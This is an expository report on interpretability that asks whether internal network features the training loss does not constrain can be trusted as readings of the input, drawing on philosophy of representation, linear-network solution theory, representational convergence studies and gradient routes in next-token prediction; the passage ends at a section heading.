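# Whether internal features that training does not constrain stay tied to the training environment

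## What an unconstrained internal feature is

An unconstrained internal feature is a property of the input that a neural network's internal states encode, and that could change without affecting how well the network does the task it was trained on. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, often read these features and treat the readings as facts about the input or the network's surroundings. These readings can be trusted only if something keeps the features accurate. Training does this for features that affect the network's score, but it is much less clear what, if anything, does it for unconstrained features.

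A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn the list of numbers it receives into a new list, the layer's activations. Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the desired ones. Gradient descent computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats this many times. In its plain form, the loss depends on the activations only through the outputs, which is why internal features have any freedom.

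Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, define a feature as the inner product ⟨w, r⟩ of the residual stream r, at one layer and position, with a fixed direction w. More loosely, a feature is any property of the input or its context that the network's activations (its internal values) encode, usually along such a direction. Researchers look for features mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a known property from the activations while the network stays frozen. If the probe succeeds, the property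 is decodable. An SAE doesn't need a list of properties in advance. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then label the directions by looking at the inputs that activate them.

The running example is an image classifier. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures of single objects that varied independently in shape, texture and colour, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to name just one of these properties each. Colour did not help the networks that had to name shapes. Linear probes could still decode colour from the upper layers of these networks well above the chance rate of one in seven, though less well than before training.

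### Rewarded, indirectly rewarded and free

In the shape classifier, the loss directly rewards the shape feature. If the activations stopped separating triangles from squares, the classifier would mislabel shapes, the loss would rise, and gradient descent would adjust the weights to restore the separation.

Other features affect the reward indirectly, through another computation that uses them. A network that names shapes has to find the object's outline, and it can do this by detecting the contrast in colour between the object and the background. The labels don't include contrast, but a network that relies on it will name shapes badly when it gets the contrast wrong. Rofin and colleagues show that training a transformer can build a feature at a token even when the next token does not depend on it. This can happen because later positions use the feature (pre-caching) or because the same weights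 compute it at positions where it is needed (circuit sharing).

The remaining features have no effect on the loss. For example, the right answer is the same whether the triangle is red or blue, provided its contrast with the background is equal. In the simplest case, the last layer computes the outputs Wh from activations h. If a direction w satisfies Ww = 0, then W(h + cw) = Wh for any number c. The amount c can therefore depend on the colour of the object, on the weather, or on nothing, without changing the loss.

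Saying that a feature "could" change is ambiguous. It can mean that changing the feature alone, with the rest of the network fixed, would not raise the loss, or that some other network would do equally well without the feature. Rofin and colleagues use the second, wider test, calling a feature useless for next-token prediction if at least one optimal predictor does not compute it. Many more features count as unconstrained on this test. For example, colour contrast does if a network could find outlines by texture instead, even though a classifier that already depends on contrast would do worse without it.

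A feature is also unconstrained only relative to a particular loss, dataset and architecture. Engineers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so penalises weights that serve only to carry colour. The dataset matters at least as much. Hermann and Lampinen made a second set of images in which each shape always had its own colour, so either property was enough to predict the label. AlexNet trained on these images encoded colour almost perfectly and shape considerably less well. The architecture can also constrain features. A layer with only enough units to encode shape cannot also encode colour, and a transformer that applies the same weights at every position cannot freely drop a feature at one position while computing it at another.

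The "unconstrained features model" has a similar name but comes from a different subject, the theory of neural collapse. Tirer and Bruna (2022) describe this phenomenon in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*. When engineers keep training a classifier after its training errors have vanished, the last-layer activations for all examples of a class converge to a single point, and the points for the different classes settle into a regular arrangement. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced the model to explain this. The model drops the earlier layers and, as *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) puts it, treats the last-layer features as free optimization variables. Those features are optimized directly against the loss, so "unconstrained" there means nearly the opposite of what it means in this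 report, which is about features that training does not constrain. If collapse were complete, every triangle would produce the same last-layer activations, and no probe could read the colour from them.

### What it means to track colour

Suppose a probe reads colour well from the shape classifier. Someone who concludes that the network tracks colour could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim about a colour feature is that its value correlates with the object's colour across the training images. If most triangles in those images are red, a feature that responds to three corners meets this standard. A stronger claim is that if one triangle is repainted from red to blue and nothing else in the picture changes, the feature moves from its usual value for red to its usual value for blue. The three-corner feature fails this test. The last claim is that the feature also tracks colour outside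 the training data, such as under orange lighting, on an unfamiliar shape, or for a colour that no training image contained. A feature can respond correctly to repainting in familiar pictures and still give the wrong value under orange light. It can also give the right values on new pictures without responding to repainting, as long as the triangles in them are still red.

Low training loss is good evidence that a directly rewarded feature meets the first of these standards, correlation, on the training images. Whether it meets the other two depends on how the network generalises. For an unconstrained feature, low loss does not ensure even the correlation.

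A reading can also fail for two different reasons. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies the philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, distinguishes a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the encoding, and the content is the thing outside the network that it encodes. Interpretability papers use "feature" for both, so the word sometimes means a direction in activation space and sometimes a dog's snout.

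Vehicle and content can change separately. If we again take a layer that feeds a linear output, rotate its activations from h to Rh, and replace the output weights W with WR⁻¹, the outputs do not change, because WR⁻¹Rh = Wh. The colour information remains, but it lies along a different direction, so a probe fitted before the rotation will misread it. If instead the direction stays fixed but gradually comes to respond to brightness rather than hue, the old probe will still output colour names, but they will be wrong whenever brightness does not predict hue.

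The two changes can look alike if we examine only the old probe's errors. Fitting a new probe helps distinguish them. If the new probe succeeds, the information has survived. If it fails, the information may be gone, or it may persist in a form that this kind of probe cannot read. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Use and usability*, their review of how several fields use the word "representation".

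### Whether an unselected feature can be wrong

Teleological theories in the philosophy of mind give a reason to hesitate before calling the colour feature wrong when it has its "red" value but the classifier sees a blue triangle. These theories hold that the content of an internal state depends on functions, and most of their proponents take an item's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, 2004). An earlier version of the entry uses the heart as an example. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product.

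Fred Dretske built such a theory from the notion of indicating. A state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring doorbells. In Dretske's example, people start making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels begin to ring them, and the sound no longer indicates a visitor. By this definition, R cannot falsely indicate C, because R indicates C only when C obtains. Representation can be false, so Dretske defines it by function: R must have the *function* of indicating C. Error is possible because R can fail to perform that function.

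Ruth Millikan puts more weight on how a system uses the state. In her theory, a producer makes a representation and a consumer uses it, and the representation's content is the condition that had to hold for past consumers to succeed in the normal way. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving passes, and the prey-catching system responds by darting out the tongue. This fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so for Millikan the signal means that frog food is present.

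Both theories allow learning as well as evolution to supply functions, so they may also apply to trained networks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies them to language models by treating training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss. The paper acknowledges an important difference, which is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. This does not seem to weaken the comparison much, because an item gets its function when its effect explains why it is there, and gradient descent meets that condition at least as well as mutation does.

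On this account, the shape feature has the function of indicating shape and can misrepresent it. The colour feature has no such function and is more like the sound of a heartbeat, which is useful to doctors even though the heart's function is not to inform them. Researchers may likewise learn a good deal by probing the colour feature. But if the feature has its "red" value for a blue triangle, nothing in the network has malfunctioned, and the mistake was made by whoever relied on the reading.

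Indirectly rewarded features are harder to classify. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. The state leads the kimu to climb a hill each morning towards red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the area is free of snorf, and the kimu do not represent red. Pietroski thought this absurd. Karen Neander's causal version of the theory avoids this conclusion, because the mechanism was selected for its disposition to respond to red. It is similarly unclear whether the contrast feature in the classifier represents contrast or the presence of an outline. Training corrects the feature only where its errors make the classifier misname shapes, so a researcher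 who reads it as a measure of contrast is relying on accuracy that training does not fully enforce.

The best-known objection to theories that tie content to past selection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a being physically identical to an ordinary person but without any history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents it as a challenge because Swampman would function exactly as the person does. A network whose randomly generated weights happened to match those of a trained classifier would raise the same difficulty. The paper finds a useful reply in Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes the evolutionary requirement and bases content on what the system is set up to do with a state. That may allow the shape feature in the accidental network to have content, but it does not help with a colour feature that the network does not use.

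### Content from information or from use

Other theories do not rely on selection. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) identifies two kinds of principle in most of them. Information principles hold that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, and use principles hold that it represents whatever it directs further processing and behaviour towards. Researchers test for information by probing, and for use by intervention, in which they alter the activations and observe the output. Information principles seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, and use principles often do not determine what a state represents, so theorists increasingly appeal to both.

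Whether the colour feature represents colour can depend on which principle we choose. Under the information principle, it represents colour if it correlates with colour. Under the use principle, it represents nothing if it changes nothing downstream, and a probe cannot show that it has any downstream effect.

The information principle is permissive. In the least restrictive sense that Baker and colleagues describe, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. But this sense does not allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image will reach to the wrong side, yet their visual states carry exactly as much information about the scene as before. Similarly, a brain area that responds both to faces and to electric outlets that look like faces would correctly represent "face or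 outlet". The response to an outlet is an error only relative to a task, such as recognising other people. The network's own task provides no such standard for an unconstrained feature, so the standard comes from the labels the researcher uses to fit the probe.

Some philosophers doubt that representation requires the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and misrepresentation is possible. It rejects the third because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps the possibility of error but derives it from the algorithm rather than from history. Suppose a network nearly implements an algorithm for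 judging whether two shapes are the same. If it enters the state for "same" when the shapes differ, and gives the wrong label, it has misrepresented them. This account applies only to states that have a place in the algorithm, so it does not cover a colour feature that the algorithm does not use.

The dispute over theories of content therefore matters less here than one might expect. An idle feature has no standard of correctness under theories based on selection, use or place in an algorithm. Theories based on information give it content, but still no standard of correctness.

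*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a more optimistic argument, borrowed from the "no miracles" defence of scientific realism. It argues that networks predict new data so successfully that it would be a miracle if their internal representations did not at least approximately correspond to things in the world. This has some force for the features a network uses to make its predictions. But the shape classifier would name new shapes just as well if its colour feature were scrambled, so its success is no evidence that the colour feature corresponds to anything.

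### Whether "feature" names a real unit

All of this assumes that there is a single correct way to pick out the colour feature. Many researchers would like features to be the basic variables of the network's computation, like the variables in a program. In practice they often settle for a pattern that they can recognise and manipulate, and different tools find different patterns. For example, a network might represent seven colours and seven shapes as fourteen separate directions. A large enough SAE could describe the same activations with forty-nine directions, one for each combination, such as "red triangle" or "blue triangle". It isn't obvious which of these sets, if either, matches the variables the network computes with.

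Recent evidence has not settled whether neurons or the directions SAEs learn are the better units. SAEs became popular because individual neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs, so sparsity alone is no reason to prefer SAE directions.

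A feature's prominence is also a poor guide to its role in the network's output. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It output both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over half of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. An analyst who ranked features by variance would have dismissed the hard property, although the network computed it as accurately as the easy one.

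The word "feature" also covers different kinds of content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) discusses a remark by Chalmers that talk of "features" tends to hide whether a network represents an object, a property or a relation. In a picture of a triangle, a feature for red may be active because the triangle is red or because the background is. A probe trained on pictures with plain white backgrounds cannot distinguish the two cases.

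Researchers can test whether a reading is trustworthy without first agreeing on a list of units. Experiments can check whether a direction tracks the triangle's colour when the triangle is repainted or the lighting changes, even if the direction is not a basic variable of the computation. The claim that the direction is the network's own variable for colour needs further evidence that the network computes with it.

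## How much of a network's internal representation the loss leaves free

Even a very small network can reach zero loss with many different internal features. Take a network with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, whose task is to output x₁. In the training data, x₂ varies but makes no difference to the right answer, and x₃ is always 0. Between input and output, the network has two hidden units:

h₁ = x₁

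h₂ = k·x₂ + m·x₃

The output is h₁, which equals x₁ whatever the weights k and m are, so the loss is always zero. Its gradient with respect to k and m is therefore also zero, and plain gradient descent leaves both weights unchanged.

Suppose k = 1 and m = 2, and a researcher wants to read x₂ from h₂. On the training data x₃ is 0, so h₂ equals x₂ and the reading is perfect. But for an input with x₂ = 1 and x₃ = −1, h₂ = 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so the researcher reads −1 when the true value is 1. The output is still correctly x₁, so the network's performance doesn't reveal the error.

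The loss leaves k free because h₂ does not affect the output. It would leave m free even if h₂ did affect the output, because m always multiplies 0 in training. A researcher can handle the freedom in k. A probe fitted to this network would correct for the scale if k were 0.5 and for the sign if k were −1, and it would visibly fail if k were 0. The freedom in m is harder to handle because networks with m = 0 and m = 2 have the same activations on every training example. To tell them apart, the researcher has to inspect the weights or try inputs in which x₃ is not 0.

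### Every solution of a two-layer linear network

The example is one case of a general result. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives a formula for the solution manifold of a two-layer linear network, which is the set of all weights that minimise the training loss. The network computes W₂W₁x from an input x, where W₁ and W₂ are its first- and second-layer weights. The formula holds when the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output, regardless of the structure of the training data or how training reached the solution.

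Braun and colleagues divide the input into three kinds of direction. Relevant directions affect the correct output, as x₁ does. Observed but irrelevant directions, such as x₂, vary in the training data without affecting the correct output. Unobserved directions, such as x₃, never vary in the training data. The first-layer weights of any solution, written Ω₁, are then

Ω₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

The first term carries the relevant input. Vᵀ picks out the relevant directions, S scales each by how strongly the target depends on it, and Q maps them into the hidden layer. Q can be any matrix of full column rank, meaning that it keeps the relevant directions distinguishable. The network can therefore rotate, stretch or skew this part of its representation, as long as W₂ compensates. In the second term, Pᵢ picks out the observed but irrelevant part of the input, and Γ₁ can map it to the hidden units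 in almost any way. In the third, Pᵤ picks out the unobserved part, and Γ₂ can be any matrix. In the example, the three terms are the x₁ in h₁, the k·x₂ in h₂ and the m·x₃ in h₂.

The one restriction on Γ₁ is that irrelevant inputs can mix with relevant ones in the hidden layer only if the second layer can remove them again. For instance, the network could have h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and output h₁ − h₂. The output is still x₁, but h₂ must now cancel the x₂ in h₁, so altering h₂ would change the output. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses a feature even though the task does not require it. The feature is also safer to read here than in the first network, because the loss would rise if h₂ alone stopped matching x₂ on the training data.

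Braun and colleagues call the full set of solutions the general linear solutions. They identify three narrower classes within it, each of which minimises another quantity as well as the loss. In the table, "size" means the sum of the squared entries, and the last column applies each definition to the three-input network.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the loss | k and m in the example |
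|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Both free, and x₃ may also affect the output |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Both free, but x₃ cannot affect the output |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations on the training data, plus size of W₂ | k = 0, m free |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | k = 0, m = 0 |

In the example, a least-squares solution gives the right output on every input, including inputs where x₃ is not 0, but its h₂ can still give a badly wrong reading of x₂.

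General linear and least-squares solutions allow almost any hidden representation. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy. They found a solution in which the items' hidden activations, plotted together, form a drawing of an elephant. The outputs are still exactly right, but the similarities between the activations for different items reflect the drawing and not the hierarchy. In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data alone determine those similarities. The activations can still rotate or reflect as a whole, but items that are close in the hierarchy have similar activations.

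### Which pressures fix the representation

Braun and colleagues worked out when a two-layer linear network needs a more orderly representation to generalise well or tolerate noise.

Error on new data, like the training loss, depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁. Many different hidden layers give the same product, so low error on new data does not determine the representation. In the example, every choice of k and m gives zero error on every new input.

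Robustness to input noise also leaves the hidden representation free. Random noise of variance σ² in the inputs adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss, where ‖·‖² is the size defined above. This term favours least-squares solutions, but it depends only on the product W₂W₁, so their hidden layers are as free as before.

Noise in the weights, by contrast, raises the loss by an amount that grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains the training inputs and W₁X is therefore the hidden activations. In the example, the weight from h₂ to the output is 0, but if noise makes it fluctuate around 0, some of h₂ reaches the output, and more does when k is larger. The loss is therefore least sensitive to this noise when k = 0. In general, the solutions most robust to parameter noise are exactly the minimum representation-norm solutions.

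This pressure makes the representation orderly by removing x₂, which does not help a researcher who wanted to read x₂. It also leaves m free, because x₃ is 0 in training and there is nothing to leak. If the inputs are also noisy, x₃ varies slightly and a large m raises the loss too. Weight decay acts more directly because it penalises both k and m.

There is no comparable formula for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues tested them by making changes known to preserve a network's outputs. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, starting from small random weights. In some modified versions of each network, they added hidden units with no outgoing connections, like h₂ in the example. In others, they duplicated units, rescaled them, or changed how the first layer responds to unobserved inputs.

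None of these changes raised the test error when noise was close to zero. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered responses to unobserved inputs. Parameter noise harmed the networks with added, rescaled or duplicated units, although duplication did less damage because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. The linear theory predicts this pattern.

Braun and colleagues also reshaped the hidden activations of one such network so that 1,024 digits together formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Keeping the predicted classes is easier than keeping the exact outputs, so this result somewhat overstates how much freedom the loss leaves. The researchers constructed these networks deliberately, so the experiments are not evidence that ordinary training would find them.

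### What equivalent language models must share

A language model has to give a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, which might seem to leave it less freedom. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) asked what two models must have in common if they give exactly the same next-token probabilities after every possible text.

In these models, the probability of token y after text s is proportional to exp(f(s)·g(y)). The embedding f(s) is the model's final vector of activations for the text, and the unembedding g(y) is a fixed vector for the token. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens y and y′ depends only on f(s)·(g(y) − g(y′)). Any part of f(s) that is perpendicular to all such differences between unembeddings therefore cannot affect any probability.

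Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their embeddings that affect the probabilities, with a matching map for the unembeddings. These parts must have the same number of dimensions, even if one model's full embeddings have more dimensions than the other's. The rest of each embedding can differ arbitrarily.

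This result shows when a linear probe found in one model must have a counterpart in another. Suppose a researcher appends the question "Is the text written in English?" to various texts and finds that a linear probe can predict the model's answer from its embedding of the text alone. If the directions involved lie within the part of the embedding that affects the probabilities, such a probe exists for every model with the same distribution. A pattern that depends on the rest of the embedding may not appear in those models. The same limit applies to the unembeddings. If the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model, the two differences are guaranteed to be parallel in an equivalent model only within the part that affects the probabilities.

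The final embedding may have little or no unused part in practice. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but far fewer dimensions, so the differences between its unembeddings can easily span the whole space. Every direction of the final embedding would then affect some probability. But the theorem applies only to the final embedding, which the earlier layers can compute in different ways.

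A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, while real models trained on the same data only have similar ones. Nielsen and colleagues prove by construction that two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) while their embeddings are far from linearly related.

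The construction is easiest to picture in a classifier whose activations form one cluster for each label. If the clusters swap places and the label vectors move with them, each input still gets almost all of its probability on the right label. The swap changes only how the small remainder is divided among the wrong labels, such as whether a picture of a cat is slightly more likely to be called a dog or a truck. If the label vectors are long enough, the remainder is negligible, and so is the divergence, even though the clusters are arranged differently.

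Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found models that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, so width may limit which representations a network learns in a way that the loss does not.

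Marconato and colleagues also suspect that something besides the output distribution limits what models learn. When researchers plot the directions in which a language model's word vectors vary most, they often find that the line from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the line from "lucky" to "luckiest", and likewise for other such pairs. Large arbitrary differences in the unused parts of the vectors would hide this pattern, so those parts seem to be small, perhaps because of the training algorithm or the architecture.

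### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging about the solutions that training finds. It compares small networks that each produce a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws the image.

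One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users picked the images they liked from 15 at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations of the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a sample of the data, until it drew an effectively identical skull.

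Because the inputs are pixel positions, each hidden unit's activations also form an image, which shows how the network builds up the picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The two halves do not become symmetric until the output in the SGD network. Varying one weight in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink, whereas changes to single weights in the SGD network distort the picture in ways that mean nothing to a human viewer.

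Kumar and colleagues say the SGD network has a fractured entangled representation. The network computes one regularity, such as the shape common to both sides of the face, in several disconnected places (fracture), and computations that ought to be independent interfere with each other (entanglement). They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, and that large models may have them too.

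The skulls are good evidence that identical outputs can come from very different internal representations. The training data included every pixel, so the difference does not depend on unobserved inputs. The skulls are much weaker evidence about large models, because each network learned only one image. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on a great many skulls might represent their symmetry. SGD may not be the cause of the difference, since the Picbreeder network also started small and grew, and people guided its evolution without a fixed target. In earlier work that the paper cites, networks that evolved towards a fixed Picbreeder image also became bloated, so the fixed target may matter more than SGD.

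For language models, the paper's evidence is mostly behavioural. When asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, OpenAI's GPT-3 was right three times out of three, but when asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it was wrong three times out of three. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 answered correctly for every kind of object. They note that it could have learned a single procedure for addition, or its separate procedures could just have covered more cases. Correct answers alone can't show which is true, because networks with different internal representations can give the same output, as the two skull networks do.

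### Whether independently trained networks converge

Some of the networks that minimize the loss may have arbitrary internal representations, but that does not mean ordinary training ever produces such a network. If networks that start from different random weights end up with similar representations, then something besides the loss must also be limiting which representations they learn.

The best-known claim of this kind is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what this shared model would be.

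Huh and colleagues based their case largely on a comparison of nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten other images with the most similar activations in a vision model, and the ten other captions whose activations in a language model were most similar to those of the image's own caption. The average overlap between the two lists was higher for more capable language models.

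*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with many more images and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap was 0.135 in the original set, against about 0.01 by chance. With 15 million candidates it fell to 0.008, so the models agreed on fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, though this was still hundreds of times the chance level for a set that large. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets.

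The agreement between vision and language was stable only when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood with the dataset, keeping it at 1 per cent of the dataset's size. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that the original trend levelled off among recent ones when they measured capability with reasoning benchmarks.

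In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined a second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs. They found that wider networks get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions and measured how high the scores went by chance. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. This suggests that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall pattern of similarities.

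Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question parts of both analyses. In a larger dataset, an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from a harder test. The correction that Gröger and colleagues used can also remove or even reverse a trend. The chance level of CKA rises with the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses, and the correction tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction in all four families of language models they tested. Whether the overall geometry converges is therefore still open.

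They also studied which of several equivalent solutions training reaches, using a linear autoencoder, a two-layer linear network trained to reproduce its input. Let E be its first-layer weights and W its second-layer weights. If gradient descent takes very small steps, EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value throughout training. This quantity determines how much the final representation stretches along each direction, so the representation depends on the random starting weights, however much data the network is trained on.

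The experiments were consistent with this. Without regularisation, none of the 48 pairs of networks agreed on distances or nearest neighbours at any finite training set size. Agreement became reliable with 4,096 or more examples if training used weight decay, tied the second layer to the first, or started from small weights.

Image networks only partly followed the theory. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on distances and nearest neighbours in the representation that fed the output. But all 96 pairs also agreed on nearest neighbours without weight decay, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted. Training seems to constrain the representation more than the linear theory implies.

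Networks can also be similar for reasons other than representing the same world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so much of the similarity may come from the transformer architecture. Training text matters too. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), words on related topics clustered together in three of four models, but true synonyms did in only one. This fits better with models converging on which words tend to occur together than on what those words mean.

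Even strong convergence would be limited evidence about an unconstrained feature. These scores summarise whole representations, so two networks can score highly while differing on a feature that accounts for little of the variation. Networks can also agree and both be inaccurate. Two copies of the three-input network with k = 1 and m = 2 agree perfectly, but a researcher who reads x₂ from either will get −1 when the true value is 1. A network with m = 2 also agrees perfectly with one with m = 0 on any test set where x₃ is always 0, so only inputs of a kind that the training data left out can reveal the difference.

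## How next-token training shapes features the next token does not need

In the three-input network, h₂ gets no gradient because the output does not depend on it. This is rarely true of features in a language model. A transformer predicts the next token at every position, each position can use activations from earlier ones, and all positions share the same weights. The loss at one position can therefore shape the activations at another. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain why transformers trained only on next-token prediction (NTP) compute features that are not needed to predict the next token.

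A feature is called NTP-useless (useless for next-token prediction) if some optimal predictor does without it. Suppose a story says Maria hid a key in a drawer, then describes the weather for several sentences. A feature encoding the key's location does not help predict the words about the weather, so it is NTP-useless there. It becomes useful when Maria comes back for the key.

### Three routes for the gradient

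Let r be the residual stream at one position i and one layer. Lᵢ is the loss for predicting the token after position i, and the training loss L is the sum of these losses over all positions. Rofin and colleagues split the gradient of L into parts according to the route each part takes to the weights.

The direct part starts from Lᵢ and passes through r, rewarding features in r that help predict the next token. The pre-cached part also passes through r, but it starts from the losses at later positions, which depend on r through attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions). The shared part affects r without passing through it, because it changes weights that the transformer uses at every position.

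A stop-gradient separates the three. It leaves the network's outputs as they are, but treats r as a constant when computing the gradient, so that no gradient flows back through r. If ∇Lⱼ is the ordinary gradient of the loss at position j, and ∇Lⱼˢᵍ is the gradient with r held constant, then

direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢˢᵍ

pre-cached = sum over all j ≠ i of (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼˢᵍ)

shared = sum over all j of ∇Lⱼˢᵍ

Positions before i contribute nothing to the pre-cached part, because they cannot read r. When we add the three lines, each ∇Lⱼˢᵍ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave the sum of all the ∇Lⱼ, which is the whole gradient.

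A case with two tokens and one weight makes this concrete. Let the weight θ compute r₁ = θx₁ at the first position and r₂ = θx₂ at the second. L₁ depends on r₁, and L₂ depends on both r₁ and r₂. By the chain rule,

dL/dθ = (∂L₁/∂r₁)x₁ + (∂L₂/∂r₁)x₁ + (∂L₂/∂r₂)x₂

For r₁, these terms are, in order, the direct, pre-cached and shared gradients. If the prediction at the first position does not need r₁, the direct gradient is zero, but the other two can still train θ.

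The shared part of the gradient is a remainder, so it includes updates for quite different features that happen to change this one too. A large shared gradient is therefore weak evidence that the same feature is useful elsewhere.

### Crediting a feature's growth to each route

To find out which route produced a feature, Rofin and colleagues compare its value during training with its value in the finished network. They define the mismatch as

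R = ½(⟨w, r⟩ − ⟨w, r*⟩)²

where w is the feature's direction, r is the current residual stream and r* is the residual stream of the finished network on the same input. The influence of each part of the gradient is its inner product with the gradient of R. Influence is positive when a training step along that part brings the feature closer to its final value, and negative when it moves the feature away. Adding up the influence over all training steps gives the integrated influence.

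For plain gradient descent with small steps, the three integrated influences, multiplied by the step size, add up to roughly the initial mismatch. Most researchers train transformers with Adam, which averages recent gradients and scales the step for each weight. To keep the sum exact at each step, Rofin and colleagues keep a separate average for each of the three parts and apply the same scaling to all of them.

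The method requires two training runs because w and r* are unknown until the first run ends. The researchers fit probes to the finished network to get the directions, then repeat the run with the same starting weights and data order and record the influences. These influences measure progress towards the feature's final value, which may or may not accurately represent anything.

### Training with a route blocked

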